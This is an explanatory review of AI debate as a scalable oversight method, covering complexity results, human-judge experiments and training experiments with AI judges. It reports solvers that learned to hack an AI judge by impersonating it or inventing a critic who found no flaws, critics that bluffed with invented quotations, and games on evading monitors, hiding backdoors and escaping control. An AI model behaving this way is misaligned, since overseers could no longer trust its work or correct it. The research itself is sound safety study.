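*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) describes a version of debate that limits the work of both the judge and the honest debater. One debater, Alice, writes out her whole argument in steps that a person could check. The other, Bob, names one step he thinks is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. The number of human judgments stays the same however long the argument is. For instance, training a model to write long contracts would take no more human judgments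 per contract than training it to write short ones.

Real judges disagree, so in a second version Alice predicts how people would answer. In one example, an AI reviews research on whether caffeine helps students learn, and has to exclude studies with clear flaws. Alice predicts that 75% of people would see a clear flaw in a particular study. If Bob objects, human raters answer the question, and Alice wins if the share who see a clear flaw is close enough to 75%.

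The number of raters needed depends on how precise the estimate must be. An ordinary poll needs about 70 people to measure a 75% share to within ten percentage points, and about 7,200 to measure it to within one. Alice's predictions have to be more precise if small changes in the raters' answers can greatly change the final result. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call this sensitivity K. The number of human judgments needed grows with K², so a review that is twice as sensitive needs four times as many.

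A constant number of judgments can still be large. With the numbers in the published protocol, settling one dispute at K = 1 would take about 20 million judgments. The computer-checked version of the proof uses different numbers, and a practical scheme would surely use a weaker guarantee. The theorem is more useful for understanding how the number of judgments grows than for estimating how many a real scheme would need.

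Doubly efficient debate avoids obfuscated arguments because every step is written out and the opposing debater has enough computing power to check them all. But an AI may reach an answer quickly through patterns it learned in training, while a version of its reasoning that people could check would be far too long to write. Prover-estimator debate is partly a way to avoid writing out every step.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, instead count how many bits (ones and zeros) the judge has to read. They treat the problem as a circuit of s simple logic gates, each of which takes two inputs and produces one output. Alice writes down the output of every gate, and Bob names one that he says is wrong. The judge reads Bob's choice, which takes log₂(s) bits, and then the gate's output and its two inputs. The number of bits the judge needs, known as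 the debate query complexity (DQC), is therefore at most

DQC ≤ log₂(s) + 3

For a circuit of a million gates, this is about 23 bits, and doubling the circuit adds only one more. The main theorem shows that for every problem debate can decide efficiently, the number of bits grows only with the logarithm of the input's length. *Debate is efficient with your time* gives around 20 bits for an input of a million bits, however complex the problem. That is closer to a minimum, since the judge must read at least log₂(n) bits whenever the answer depends on all n bits of the input. If checking the debate takes a circuit of n² gates, the formula gives about 43 bits for the same input, which is still very little to read.

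But the number of bits doesn't measure how hard the judge's task is. About 20 of the 23 bits in the example only identify the gate, and a computer could read them. In a debate about the real world, the remaining check might be whether a study has a serious flaw, which could take an expert an hour. The theorem assumes that the judge reads every bit correctly, so the count stays the same if the judge is tired or if Alice chose the final question because people usually get it wrong. The 23 bits are enough only because the theorem also assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power, so Bob can always find the mistake and obfuscated arguments can't arise.

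Li and colleagues estimate how likely Bob is to lead the judge to a false part of Alice's argument when he can't find the mistake himself. Alice splits her claim into parts and says which are true. Bob first checks whether the argument is too sensitive, and if it is, Alice loses. Otherwise he picks a part at random, giving more weight to parts that matter more to the conclusion. If Alice's claim is false, he picks a false part with probability at least 1/ρ. After d rounds, the chance that he has picked a false part every time, and so brought one to the judge, is at least 1/ρ^d.

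With ρ = 4 and five rounds, that chance could be as low as 1 in 1,024. Bob might then need about 3,100 debates, each ending in one human judgment, for a 95% chance of catching the lie. That is still far fewer judgments than checking every final claim would take, since there are about 9.5 billion of them if Alice splits each claim into 99 parts. The protocol also improves on prover-estimator debate by making honesty the best policy on every question, rather than only on average.

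Li and colleagues prove that no protocol can do much better if it can only ask the judges questions and can't see how they reach their answers. The number of questions has to grow roughly as ρ^d, so stability also matters for how many human judgments are needed. If ρ were 50 instead of 4, five rounds could require hundreds of millions of judgments.

*How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) removes the opponent for tasks in which an AI's result would stay the same even if a small share of the human answers behind it were wrong. If at least 1% of the answers must be wrong to change the result, a judge who checks 299 answers at random has a 95% chance of finding a wrong one when the result has been changed. The full protocol adds mathematical checks to stop the AI from changing its record of the questions and answers along the way. This scheme doesn't need two equally capable AIs, one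 of them honest. But it uses human judgment as the standard of correctness, so a false answer that fools people will pass every check.

Smaller questions aren't always easier to judge, either. Irving and colleagues point out that many judgments depend on several lines of evidence, while a debate follows only one. One debater can summarise all the evidence and let the other challenge any part of the summary. This works when the pieces of evidence can simply be added together, but it's unclear whether it works in general. A judge who sees one flawed study may not be able to tell how much the flaw matters without knowing what the other studies found.

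## Does giving the AI an opponent protect a human judge?

An honest debater who finds a flaw in an argument still has to convince the judge that it is a flaw. Irving and colleagues based debate on the premise that this is easier than lying convincingly. If they are right, liars will usually lose, and training should push both debaters towards telling the truth as convincingly as they can. In most experiments, human judges did better with two opposing debaters than with a single AI. But those experiments mostly tested judges against ordinary lies, which may be much easier to resist than the lies most likely to fool them.

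### Why a lie might be harder to defend

Irving and colleagues built a website where two people argue about whether a photograph shows a cat or a dog, before a judge who can't see it. Each debater may reveal one pixel. Suppose the honest debater says the photograph shows a cat and a small rectangle contains its green eye. The liar, defending "dog", says the green is a blade of grass. The honest debater replies that a blade of grass would also show at the top or bottom of the rectangle. Every new lie has to fit the facts around it, and eventually the two disagree about a single pixel, which the honest debater reveals.

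In informal debate games, players who knew the rules found it extremely difficult to lie. But Irving and colleagues published no figures, and these debates end in a fact that nobody can fake. They also acknowledge that someone could believe debate works for questions about cats and dogs and still doubt that it works for complex moral questions.

Some of the rules may also feel unnatural to people. A debater has to refute only one of the opponent's points to win, which keeps debates short. If Bob makes one moving point and one weak one, and Alice shows that the weak one was misleading, Alice should win. But a judge may still side with Bob because of the moving point.

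### When a warning comes too late

The premise is about arguments that a judge can weigh after hearing both sides, so it is less convincing for a message that damages the judge's ability to weigh arguments. Irving and colleagues accept that a very capable AI might talk a person into doing something dangerous, but they think that one short sentence is unlikely to be enough and that the opponent could win by pointing out the attempt.

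But a warning is useless if the first message has already worked. Some computer programs have bugs that let an attacker take control with a single malformed message, and no later message will help. If people have a comparable weakness, an opponent can't undo the effect by arguing. The assumption that refuting is always easier therefore rules out this class of flaws in the judge, and the original proposal gives no argument for excluding them. Nobody has shown that people have a flaw this severe, though, and the altered images described earlier moved people's choices only slightly.

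Rewarding warnings also invites false ones. A debater who is about to lose can claim that the other side's next message will take over the judge's mind and that the judge must stop reading. The judge can't ask the accused debater to respond without running that risk, and the accuser's explanation might itself be manipulative.

Suppose the judge stops reading after any such warning and gives the accuser a 25% chance of winning. A debater who really was manipulating the judge then wins 75% of the time despite being caught. Raising the accuser's chance makes false warnings more attractive. If the debater on the wrong side normally wins 10% of debates, a false warning improves their odds whenever the accuser's chance is above 10%. Manipulation improves their odds, even when caught, whenever the accuser's chance is below 90%, so the judge can't deter both by choosing a single fixed chance.

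The calculation assumes that the judge can't tell true warnings from false ones. The judge could instead keep reading both sides and require the accuser to point out what is wrong with the other side's statements. This makes sense for misleading arguments, but it relies on the original assumption that the judge will recognise a good rebuttal. Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, mention holding a second debate about whether a debater is arguing fairly, but warn that this may be harder to judge than the original question. They also point out that a threat or a bribe can work even if the debater can't carry it out, as long as the judge believes it can.

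### A perfectly rational judge can still get it wrong

Kovařík and Carey leave manipulation out of their mathematical model and ask when the true answer wins if the judge reasons perfectly. In the simplest version, the world is a list of facts, and each debater reveals one fact per turn. Neither lies about a fact, because the judge could check it and punish the lie. The judge draws the correct conclusion from everything revealed, but will hear only N facts from each side.

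The honest debater wins if the answer depends on at most N facts, because they can reveal all of them without help. If it depends on even one more, the judge can end up completely wrong.

For example, suppose a claim is true only if 20 conditions all hold, and the judge gives each a 50% chance. All 20 do hold, but each debater has only ten turns. The honest debater shows that ten of the conditions hold, while the liar spends ten turns on true but irrelevant statements. The judge now gives the claim a probability of 1 in 1,024 and rejects it.

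A liar can also stall by raising doubts that sound serious but have obscure answers. If each answer takes three turns, an honest debater with ten turns can answer three doubts and has one turn left to make a case. On other questions, every new fact reverses the conclusion, so the judge sides with whoever spoke last.

That last failure suggests a test that doesn't require knowing the right answer. Developers can rerun the debate with the speaking order reversed, and if the outcome changes a lot, the debate probably isn't tracking the truth. But the test would miss the claim with 20 conditions, where the liar wins in either order. It could also miss an error that makes judges favour the same wrong answer every time.

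Debate does better in the model when the evidence comes in independent pieces, like the pros and cons of buying a car. Each piece then shifts the judge's log-odds (the logarithm of the odds that a claim is true) by a fixed amount, and both debaters present their strongest pieces first. Suppose the true side has 20 pieces worth 1 each, the false side has three worth 2 each, and the judge starts undecided. After three turns each, the total is 3 − 6 = −3, and the judge gives the true side a 5% chance of being right. After ten turns, it is 10 − 6 = 4, or 98%. Short debates can therefore favour a side with a few strong pieces of evidence over one with many weaker ones. This is a problem because judges can't read much.

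### Someone has to find the rebuttal

Debate also needs the honest side to have an answer to bad arguments. *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*, an essay on why debate might work, states this assumption as "defeaters have defeaters". For every bad argument there is an explanation of why it is bad, and for every bad explanation there is an explanation of what is wrong with it. One reason to believe this is that it is hard to see how a plan could violate people's values if nobody could ever explain to them what was wrong with it. But the essay concedes that the underlying hypothesis isn't clearly true or false.

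Even when a lie can be rebutted, an opponent protects the judge only if the honest debater finds the rebuttal, which obfuscated arguments can prevent, and the judge is more convinced by it than by a false one. *Debate Minus Factored Cognition* proposes scoring each statement separately to encourage honesty. A debater gains one point for a convincing rebuttal, loses two when the other side convincingly rebuts them, and may concede at any time. Under these rules, rebutting a lie raises a debater's expected score only if the rebuttal is more than twice as likely to succeed as a dishonest reply to it. If every argument has some reply that the judge finds convincing, an honest debater may do best by conceding early.

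The essay's author later accepted that changing the scores doesn't solve the underlying problem. If a liar can always find another convincing reply, the judge can't tell an honest debate from a dishonest one. Debate therefore works only if convincing lies run out, or are at least harder to find than convincing truths. Whether this is true depends on people, so it takes experiments to find out.

### Experiments that hide the evidence from the judge

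Researchers testing debate need questions whose answers they know but the judge doesn't. Irving and colleagues suggested giving the debaters information that the judge can't see, as a substitute for debaters who are more intelligent than the judge. Most early experiments with people used questions about long stories.

In 2022, Alicia Parrish and colleagues found that debates of one or two turns did not help people answer hard reading-comprehension questions. But in 2023, Michael and colleagues reported that judges who could not see the story being debated were more accurate after debate than after consultancy. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, many of the errors in consultancy arose because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence. An opponent can prevent this by quoting the passage that the consultant left out.

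Khan, Hughes and colleagues replaced the human debaters with AI systems in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). The AI systems drafted 16 versions of each argument and used the best. Human judges were more accurate than AI judges in every format. Making debaters more persuasive also made judges more accurate. In contrast, *Confirmation bias* notes that stronger consultants made judges less accurate, because judges agreed with them more often whether the consultants were right or wrong. This contrast is some of the best evidence for the premise, because it suggests that added persuasive skill helps the honest debater more than the dishonest one when both have it.

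These results come from experiments that hid the story from the judge, which limits how far they apply. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* attributes debate's advantage in such experiments to the evidence debaters reveal. Quoting more of a difficult proof may not help a judge who can't follow it. When Kenton and colleagues gave judges the same information as the debaters in 2024, debate did not consistently beat asking the judge directly. Their judges were AI models, so human judges might have gained more from debate.

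### Judges who already lean towards an answer

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), Rahman, Issaka and colleagues tested debate on a contentious subject, COVID-19. People with mainstream or sceptical beliefs about the disease judged factual claims about it, with help from either two opposing AI systems or a single AI consultant. Their accuracy rose by 6.9% over the course of a debate and fell by 1.3% in consultancy. The conference version reports a 10% overall advantage for debate over consultancy, with improvements of 15.2% for mainstream judges and 4.7% for sceptical ones.

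Debate helped both groups, but it helped the sceptics less, even though they presumably had more to correct. One possible reason, which Irving and colleagues had anticipated, is that a debate follows one line of argument, and that line may rest on a premise that both debaters accept but the judge doesn't. For instance, a judge who distrusts a health agency may ignore a correct rebuttal that relies on its figures.

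Judges can also lean towards an answer simply because an AI gave it. In the main experiment in *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues asked 106 people 48 questions each about surgery, two areas of law and the invented language Lojban. Participants saw GPT-4's answer, which was right 75% of the time, and then spent about 20 minutes per question researching it online. Their confidence in GPT-4's answer rose after the research even when the answer was wrong. Some said they had found nothing to contradict the answer and took this as support for it.

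Half the participants also received research suggestions written by GPT-4, which did not improve their accuracy (73% with them, 74% without). For the questions GPT-4 had got wrong, experts thought only 39% of its suggestions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer. Nobody in this experiment argued against the AI, so participants had to find the opposing case themselves, which a debate opponent would do for them.

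But an opponent that argues only once may not be enough to protect the judge. In a preliminary experiment with 192 people, Recchia and colleagues let everyone chat with an older model and showed half of them a short AI-written argument for each answer. Those who saw the arguments were right 73% of the time, and the others 69%. Neither group beat the model's own accuracy of 75%, so both would have done at least as well by accepting its answers.

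### A test on unfamiliar science

Carro, Mester and colleagues removed the hidden text in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. They wrote 100 pairs of true and false claims about ten scientific and technological developments, such as supersonic aircraft and images of black holes. Across five experiments, 507 people judged these claims. The comparison between debate and consultancy uses judgments from 172 of those people.

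Participants chose the claim they believed and rated their confidence. Some then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, with three turns of up to 100 words on each side. Others questioned a single copy that defended either the true claim or the false one. Everyone then chose again.

| | Debate (92 judges) | Consultancy (80 judges) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct before | 41.3% | 51.3% |
| Correct after | 57.6% | 48.8% |
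| Switched from wrong to right | 19 of 54 | 16 of 39 |
| Switched from right to wrong | 4 of 38 | 18 of 41 |
| Average confidence, out of 100 | 58 → 68 | 57 → 73 |

In this experiment, the opponent helped mainly by keeping people from abandoning correct answers. Debate and consultancy corrected similar shares of the people who started out wrong, but 44% of those who started out right ended up wrong after consultancy, compared with 11% after debate. Presumably about half of the people in consultancy faced a consultant defending the false claim, so those consultants may have won over most of the people they faced who had started out right.

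Consultancy also raised judges' confidence more than debate did, without improving accuracy. This matters if developers want to use only the verdicts that judges feel sure about. Carro and colleagues found that after debates, accuracy was 61.3% across all the verdicts they pooled, but 75% among judges who rated their confidence at 85 or higher. Using only those high-confidence verdicts would mean discarding nearly three-quarters of the total. A debater who learned to make judges confident could also make this filter less reliable.

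The debate group's improvement in accuracy was statistically significant, but the group happened to start at 41.3%, well below chance. Judges who abandoned their initial beliefs and tossed a coin would have improved to about 50%. The group had only 92 people, so its final accuracy of 57.6% has a margin of error of about ten percentage points and isn't clearly better than guessing. The difference between the two groups' changes in accuracy is about 19 points, give or take 17.

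People who began with a false belief about the general topic improved the most, the reverse of the pattern in the COVID-19 experiment. They went from 20% to 44% correct, so they were still wrong more often than right. People probably hold weaker views about exascale computing than about a pandemic, which would make them easier to correct. Those who began with a false belief also had more room to improve than those who began with the right one. Neither group's change was statistically significant on its own.

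Carro and colleagues also tested whether a debate about one claim helped people judge another claim on the same topic. Accuracy on the second claim was 58.4%, almost the same as on the debated claim and again not clearly above chance. Majority votes gave a larger gain than individual judgments. Most AI judges did not benefit from the debates.

### Is consultancy a fair comparison?

Part of debate's advantage comes from how often researchers make the consultant lie. Suppose the consultant is right a share c of the time, and the judge accepts a share r of its right answers and w of its wrong ones. When there are two possible answers, the judge's accuracy is

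c × r + (1 − c) × (1 − w)

A trusting judge might accept 90% of a consultant's right answers and 70% of its wrong ones. This judge's accuracy is 60% if the consultant is right half the time and 84% if the consultant is right 90% of the time, even though the judge is no better at spotting a lie. A debate that raised accuracy to 75% would therefore look better than the first consultant but worse than the second.

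*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* therefore argues for comparing debate with open consultancy, in which the AI defends the answer it favours. When *Confirmation bias* appeared, its authors knew of no published test in which an oversight scheme beat open consultancy with human judges and a leading model. The newer experiment by Carro and colleagues doesn't fill this gap, because they told the consultant which side to take.

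Assigned lying, though, has an advantage for measuring how well judges resist deception. In open consultancy, a mostly honest model would tell few lies, so a judge who believed everything would score well but be helpless if the model later began to deceive. Open consultancy is still useful for testing whether debate adds anything when the model usually tells the truth.

### The average lie and the best lie

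In the debate scheme that Irving and colleagues proposed, neither debater has to lie, and both may even defend the same answer. The researchers assign one debater to lie only as a test. If the honest debater can beat any liar, honesty is the best strategy, and a system trained to play well enough should become honest. A win over one particular liar is much weaker evidence that honesty is the best strategy.

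In the experiment by Carro and colleagues, the AI that argued for the false claim had several handicaps. The researchers had written the claim, so the AI couldn't look for a more tempting one. It had no information about the judge's beliefs. It had also never trained on judges' verdicts, so it couldn't learn which arguments worked on them. Carro and colleagues therefore describe their results as evidence about average performance, not about the worst claim an adversary could find.

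A debater who chooses the claim can still fool judges who are rarely wrong on average, as with the final questions described earlier. An experiment with 92 judges and 100 pairs of claims has about one judge per pair, far too few to identify claims that would fool nearly everyone.

The liar may also have argued less persuasively than it could have. Developers train models like Claude to be truthful, and Carro and colleagues had to instruct the debaters to hold their positions so that they wouldn't drift towards agreement. The same group had found in 2025 that AI debaters are more persuasive when they argue for what they believe. Some of the honest debater's advantage in these experiments may therefore come from the liar's lack of practice, which training could remove.

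Irving and colleagues ran one experiment in which the liar searched for the best lie, but the judge was a small image classifier. Two programs argued about which digit a handwritten image showed by taking turns revealing real pixels to a judge that couldn't see the rest. The researchers tested all nine possible lies for each image. Before every move, the programs simulated 10,000 continuations of the game, with full access to the judge. The honest side still won on 88.9% of images with six pixels revealed in total. The judge identified the digit only 59.4% of the time when it saw six random pixels without a debate.

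Much of this protection came from a rule that the liar had to name a digit at the start. Without the rule, any wrong guess by the judge counted as a win for the liar, and the honest side won only 74.4% of the time. With four pixels, the rule raised the honest side's win rate from 59.7% to 85.2%. Making debaters commit to an answer is easy with human judges too, although people can reinterpret a vague answer in ways they can't reinterpret a digit.

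The judge's errors on random pixels were scattered across the digits, but the lies that succeeded in debates were concentrated on 8 and 9, and it was especially easy to pass off a 4 as a 9. The search had found the judge's weak points, even though an equally capable opponent used the same search to defend the truth. A debater can't try out 10,000 arguments on a person before every statement, but it could try them on a model trained to predict that person's verdicts.

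## Does the protection last when debaters are trained against the judge?

In the most informative training experiment so far, a model trained to please an AI judge soon learned to fool it, and adding an opponent largely prevented this. But the opponent then learned to fool the judge too, until the researchers limited the length of its messages. All the judges in these experiments were AI models, so the results are only indirect evidence about human judges.

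### Why AI judges take people's place

Training needs far more verdicts than people can give. A modest run might use 100 steps of 512 debates each, or 51,200 verdicts. At five minutes per verdict, that is almost 4,300 hours of judging, and researchers need several runs to rule out chance. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* involved no training, yet it still used more than 75,000 verdicts from AI judges, about 150 times as many as from people.

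Some work is also too long for people to read. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a Google DeepMind paper, notes that an AI agent's attempt at a single task can run to millions of tokens. One million tokens is about 750,000 words, or more than 70 hours of reading at 170 words a minute. The researchers therefore expect developers to use current AI systems to reward the next generation, while people design the rules of the debate and audit the results. In that case, AI judges are part of the actual oversight scheme, and human mistakes would enter through the rules and the audits.

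AI judges, like people, make systematic errors that a model can learn to exploit in training. Experiments with AI judges can measure how quickly this happens and whether an opponent slows it down, but not which errors people make or how many. Even AI judges differ from one another. After reading debates about unfamiliar science, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, though the fall may be due to chance.

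The AI judges in the training experiments also stay fixed. A person who kept reading solutions containing self-praise would presumably become suspicious, whereas the same trick can work on a fixed model every time. But people, unlike a fixed model, get tired.

### Training with and without a critic

*Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) was the first paper to report that training models to win debates made AI judges more accurate, after earlier attempts had failed. But the experiment assigned each debater a side, and that side was wrong half the time, so it couldn't show whether training leads a model to choose better answers.

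Kenton, Janzer and colleagues tested this in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback). They trained a model similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition-style mathematics problems. The AI judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which solved 66.7% of the held-out problems on its own. The model started slightly below that level and soon overtook it.

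In the simplest version, the model wrote a solution and the AI judge decided whether the final answer was correct. In the debate version, a critic attacked the solution before the judge decided. The same model played solver and critic, with different instructions. The judge voted eight times, so six votes for the solution earned the solver 0.75 and the critic 0.25. A third version, included for comparison, rewarded the solver for matching the true answer, which the other two versions used only to measure the results.

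Kenton and colleagues measure judge hacking with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC). It is 1 when verdicts always match the truth and about 0 when they are unrelated to it:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

TP is the number of right answers the AI judge accepts, and TN the number of wrong answers it rejects. FP is the number of wrong answers it accepts, and FN the number of right answers it rejects. Suppose a model gives 70 right answers and 30 wrong ones, and the AI judge accepts 63 of the right ones and 9 of the wrong ones. The MCC is 0.61. If it later accepts 68 right answers and 27 wrong ones, the model's average reward rises from 0.72 to 0.95, but the MCC drops to 0.15.

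A falling MCC alone doesn't prove hacking, because a better solver may make subtler honest mistakes. But without a critic, the solver's accuracy also began to fall while its reward kept rising, which honest improvement can't explain.

| Source of reward | Peak accuracy | After the peak |
|---|---|---|
| AI judge alone | 72.6% | Fell |
| AI judge with a critic | 74.7% | Held steady |
| True answers | 77.3% | Levelled off |

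The critic recovered about 45% of the gap between the AI judge alone and the true answers. That is only two percentage points, and Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that the published 99.9% probability that debate had the higher peak is overconfident, because it treats several attempts at the same problem as independent. The steadiness after the peak matters more, because developers who don't know the right answers can't tell when accuracy has peaked, so they can't stop training there.

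Some of this steadiness may come from slower training. Kenton and colleagues cut the learning rate to a quarter in the debate version to keep it stable, and only half of each batch trained the solver. A solver that learns more slowly may also pick up tricks more slowly. This probably isn't the whole explanation, because the solver and critic both seem to have stopped improving about 40% of the way through training, and accuracy held up long after that. A run without a critic at the same slow rate would help show how much slower training contributes.

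### What the solver learned

By the time training without a critic was 30% complete, the solver was impersonating the AI judge or a critic in about 90% of its solutions. In one problem, a secretary types letters from the top of a pile, and the solver had to count the possible typing orders after lunch. It wrongly assumed that the secretary would always type the last letter first, then added remarks from an invented critic who could find no flaws. The AI judge accepted the answer. Over the course of training, its explanations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

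Such tricks may generalize more easily than mathematical skill. When Kenton and colleagues trained on only a fifth of the problems, the ability to please the AI judge carried over to new problems better than the ability to solve them. They suggest that an AI judge has much the same weaknesses on every problem, while mathematical skills are more specific. If so, a few exploitable problems in the training set could teach a model a trick that works on many others.

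Showing the AI judge two solutions and asking which was better didn't help. The solver learned to exploit these comparisons faster than it learned to exploit verdicts on single solutions, because the AI judge's preferences depended on things other than correctness. This is discouraging for RLHF, which also relies on comparisons, although people may compare answers differently.

The reward also affected behaviour more than the instructions did. When Kenton and colleagues told the solver to give wrong answers, it learned to ignore the instruction because right answers earned more. They told the critic to confirm correct solutions, but it learned to attack those too because it earned nothing by agreeing. An instruction to be honest may therefore do little to protect judges if the reward favours something else.

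### A weaker judge and a rebuttal

People will often have to judge problems they can't solve. To imitate this, Kenton and colleagues turned off the AI judge's private reasoning and limited its verdicts to fewer than fifty words. Without a critic, the solver learned to fool this weaker AI judge very quickly. Adding a critic helped, but the critic often bluffed by inventing quotations from the solution or claiming that the solver had misread the problem.

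Letting the solver reply to the critic made it more accurate still, almost matching a solver trained with the normal AI judge and a single critique. In preliminary tests, adding a rebuttal did not help the normal AI judge, presumably because it could already recognize most of the bluffs.

This is encouraging for human judges, but the solver's rebuttals relied partly on bold type, capitals and accusations against the critic rather than clear reasoning. The AI judge also started out less reliable than the normal judge with a critic, and its reliability fell at about the same rate.

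### The critic's advantage and the word limit

Debate failed in early runs that put no limit on the critic's messages. The critic wrote longer and longer attacks, which persuaded the AI judge, and soon won on almost every problem. The solver's accuracy collapsed. Kenton and colleagues conclude that debate training will probably lead to judge hacking unless developers restrict the players.

To stop the critic from dominating, they penalised critiques longer than 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run, but did not limit its private reasoning. The penalty worked, though at 150 words the critic became more aggressive and still occasionally dominated. The solver's accuracy remained stable.

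A short word limit may not leave a critic enough room to explain a subtle error. On these problems, runs with different limits reached similar peak accuracy, so cutting the limit from 150 words to 50 seems to have done little harm. But a single wrong step in a calculation is easy to point out, while an objection to a research plan may depend on several facts and how they connect. A critic with 50 words might have to leave out the part that makes the objection convincing.

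A limit might help people too, since AI systems lost their persuasive lead over coached debaters when researchers restricted the length and speed of the AI responses. The debates that helped people judge unfamiliar science also had a word limit, chosen to hold readers' attention, so they don't show how people would cope with a critic that had no limit.

A critic that can recognise a wrong answer may still be unable to persuade the judge, and word limits don't solve this problem. Kenton and colleagues trained a critic with the true answers, rewarding it either for classifying solutions correctly or for convincing the AI judge of the correct verdict. It learned to classify solutions reasonably well but made only slow progress at convincing the judge, perhaps because the judge was too stubborn or too inconsistent to learn from.

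The Google DeepMind team accepts that the critic may lie, because developers would keep only the solver's first answer after training. This makes sense if false attacks only force the solver to write solutions that withstand them. But the same model learned both roles, and the experiment didn't test whether lying as the critic made the model less honest in other settings.

### A similar experiment with a different outcome

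Kenton and colleagues compare their result with concurrent work by Wells and colleagues, who also trained a solver and a critic on mathematics problems, with a weaker AI as the judge. The solver became more accurate, but judge hacking got worse. The critic learned to make harsh, spurious attacks, and the judge rejected more and more correct solutions. When the critic had two turns, it learned to agree with the solution in the first and attack it in the second, when the solver could no longer reply.

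The solver was able to improve while the AI judge got worse because the training compares several attempts at the same problem. If the AI judge accepts right answers 15% of the time and wrong ones 5% of the time, right answers still earn more reward on average. The solver can keep learning until the critic removes that difference.

Kenton and colleagues attribute the different outcome mainly to task difficulty. The models in the other experiment had largely mastered their problems before training, which is probably why the researchers weakened them by limiting their private reasoning to 768 tokens. This explanation is plausible because a critic that mostly sees correct solutions has few real errors to report and can win only by inventing some.

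Wells and colleagues instead blame the rules, under which the critic gains only by persuading the AI judge that the solution is wrong and always speaks last. Both rules also applied in the main version of debate that Kenton and colleagues used, so these rules alone can't explain the difference. The word limit might, since the critic in the Google DeepMind experiment also dominated when there was no limit. Neither experiment varied these factors one at a time.

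Guan and Hou's failed attempt to train prover-estimator debate doesn't help decide between these explanations. Their trained prover hardly differed from the original model, even at 8 billion parameters, so the experiment provides little evidence about how well a judge would withstand a debater that had learned to win.

It is also unclear whether the critic needs training at all. In the Google DeepMind experiment, fixed critics did no better than having no critic. *RLAC* (Wu and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that a critic trained alongside the model worked better than a fixed one on factual writing and code. But in the experiment that selected the best of ten outputs, having a critic helped, and optimising it added little more. Such selection applies less pressure than a full training run, so a fixed critic may look adequate there and still fail once the solver has had time to learn which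 errors the critic misses.

### When a critic helps at all

Even an untrained critic doesn't always help. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal) tested five pairs of models on programming and logic puzzles. In each pair, the stronger model proposed a solution and also acted as critic, free to agree or disagree, while the weaker model judged. The critic improved the verdicts in three pairs and made no difference in the other two.

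The critic helped when it was better than the AI judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and when the AI judge checked the critic's claims instead of summarising them. In the three successful pairs, the critic mainly stopped the AI judge from accepting wrong solutions, reducing that error by 7 to 10 percentage points. This is the more harmful error in training because it rewards bad work.

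In one of the unsuccessful pairs, the AI judge checked the solution in 67–82% of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 16–31% with one. So a critic can make a judge less careful, much as people tend to stop checking a machine that is usually right.

An AI judge that checks more may still follow the critic's mistakes. In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a later account that adds mathematics problems, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal report that in one of the successful pairs, the judge's recall (the share of cases it identified correctly) was 0.88 when the critic was right and 0.47 when it was wrong. Critics probably make more mistakes on harder problems, which could account for some of the drop. But Elasky and colleagues suspect that the judge often accepted the critic's opinion without checking it. If so, the improvement would last only as long as the critic remained honest.

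Julian Michael, who worked on the earlier experiments with debate and consultancy, objected that a critic who can simply agree is more like an assistant to the grader than an opponent. The experiment still shows when a judge can benefit from honest criticism, but not what happens once the critic gains from misleading the judge.

Rebuttals helped the weakened AI judge during training but made no difference in the successful pairs on programming and logic puzzles. These results are compatible, because a critic that hasn't learned to bluff gives the solver less to rebut.

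### How oversight changes as the gap grows

The AI judge in the Google DeepMind experiment wasn't far behind the model it supervised. It could solve 66.7% of the problems itself, compared with 74.7% for the solver trained with a critic. A more capable system would probably make a better critic, but its claims would also be harder for the judge to check.

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, estimated how the chance of successful oversight falls as this gap widens. They had models of different abilities play four games in which one side tries to deceive and the other tries to prevent it. They then gave each model an Elo rating, the system used in chess, for each role. The chance that the overseer wins is

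p = 1 / (1 + 10^((D − V) / 400))

where D is the deceiver's rating in the game and V is the overseer's. With equal ratings, the overseer wins half the time. If the deceiver is 400 points ahead, the overseer wins one time in eleven.

Engels and colleagues related these ratings to the models' general ability, as measured by Chatbot Arena scores. The table gives their estimates for a 400-point gap in those scores, at which users would prefer the stronger model's answer about ten times in eleven.

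| Game | The overseer's task | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Choose the correct side | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the secret killer in a group of players | 13.5% |
| Backdoor code | Spot sabotage hidden in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargame | Stop an AI from escaping in a role-play | 9.4% |

At this gap, the judge in a debate does barely better than a coin toss, which would be right 50% of the time. That high baseline makes debate look much safer than the other games, where a player who acts at random almost never wins.

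The trends within the debate game are more encouraging. On questions about common misconceptions, more capable AI judges did better, while more capable debaters weren't harder to judge. This pattern didn't hold on every set of questions, and on one set, greater ability in either the judge or the debater made little difference. Engels and colleagues also only instructed the models to deceive. None of the models had learned an overseer's weaknesses by training against it, so the estimates could be too optimistic for debaters trained to win.

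A large gap can be crossed in stages, as in recursive reward modelling. If the gap is 400 points, the overseer has a 400-point advantage in the game against a deceiver of equal general ability, and each extra point of general ability adds one point in the game for both sides, then a single step succeeds 50% of the time. Two steps of 200 points succeed 76% of the time each, or 58% together. Three steps succeed together only 56% of the time, because every step has to succeed. If the overseer has no such advantage, a single step succeeds 9% of the time and two steps only 6%. The calculation treats the steps as independent, which they won't be if errors pass from one overseer to the next.

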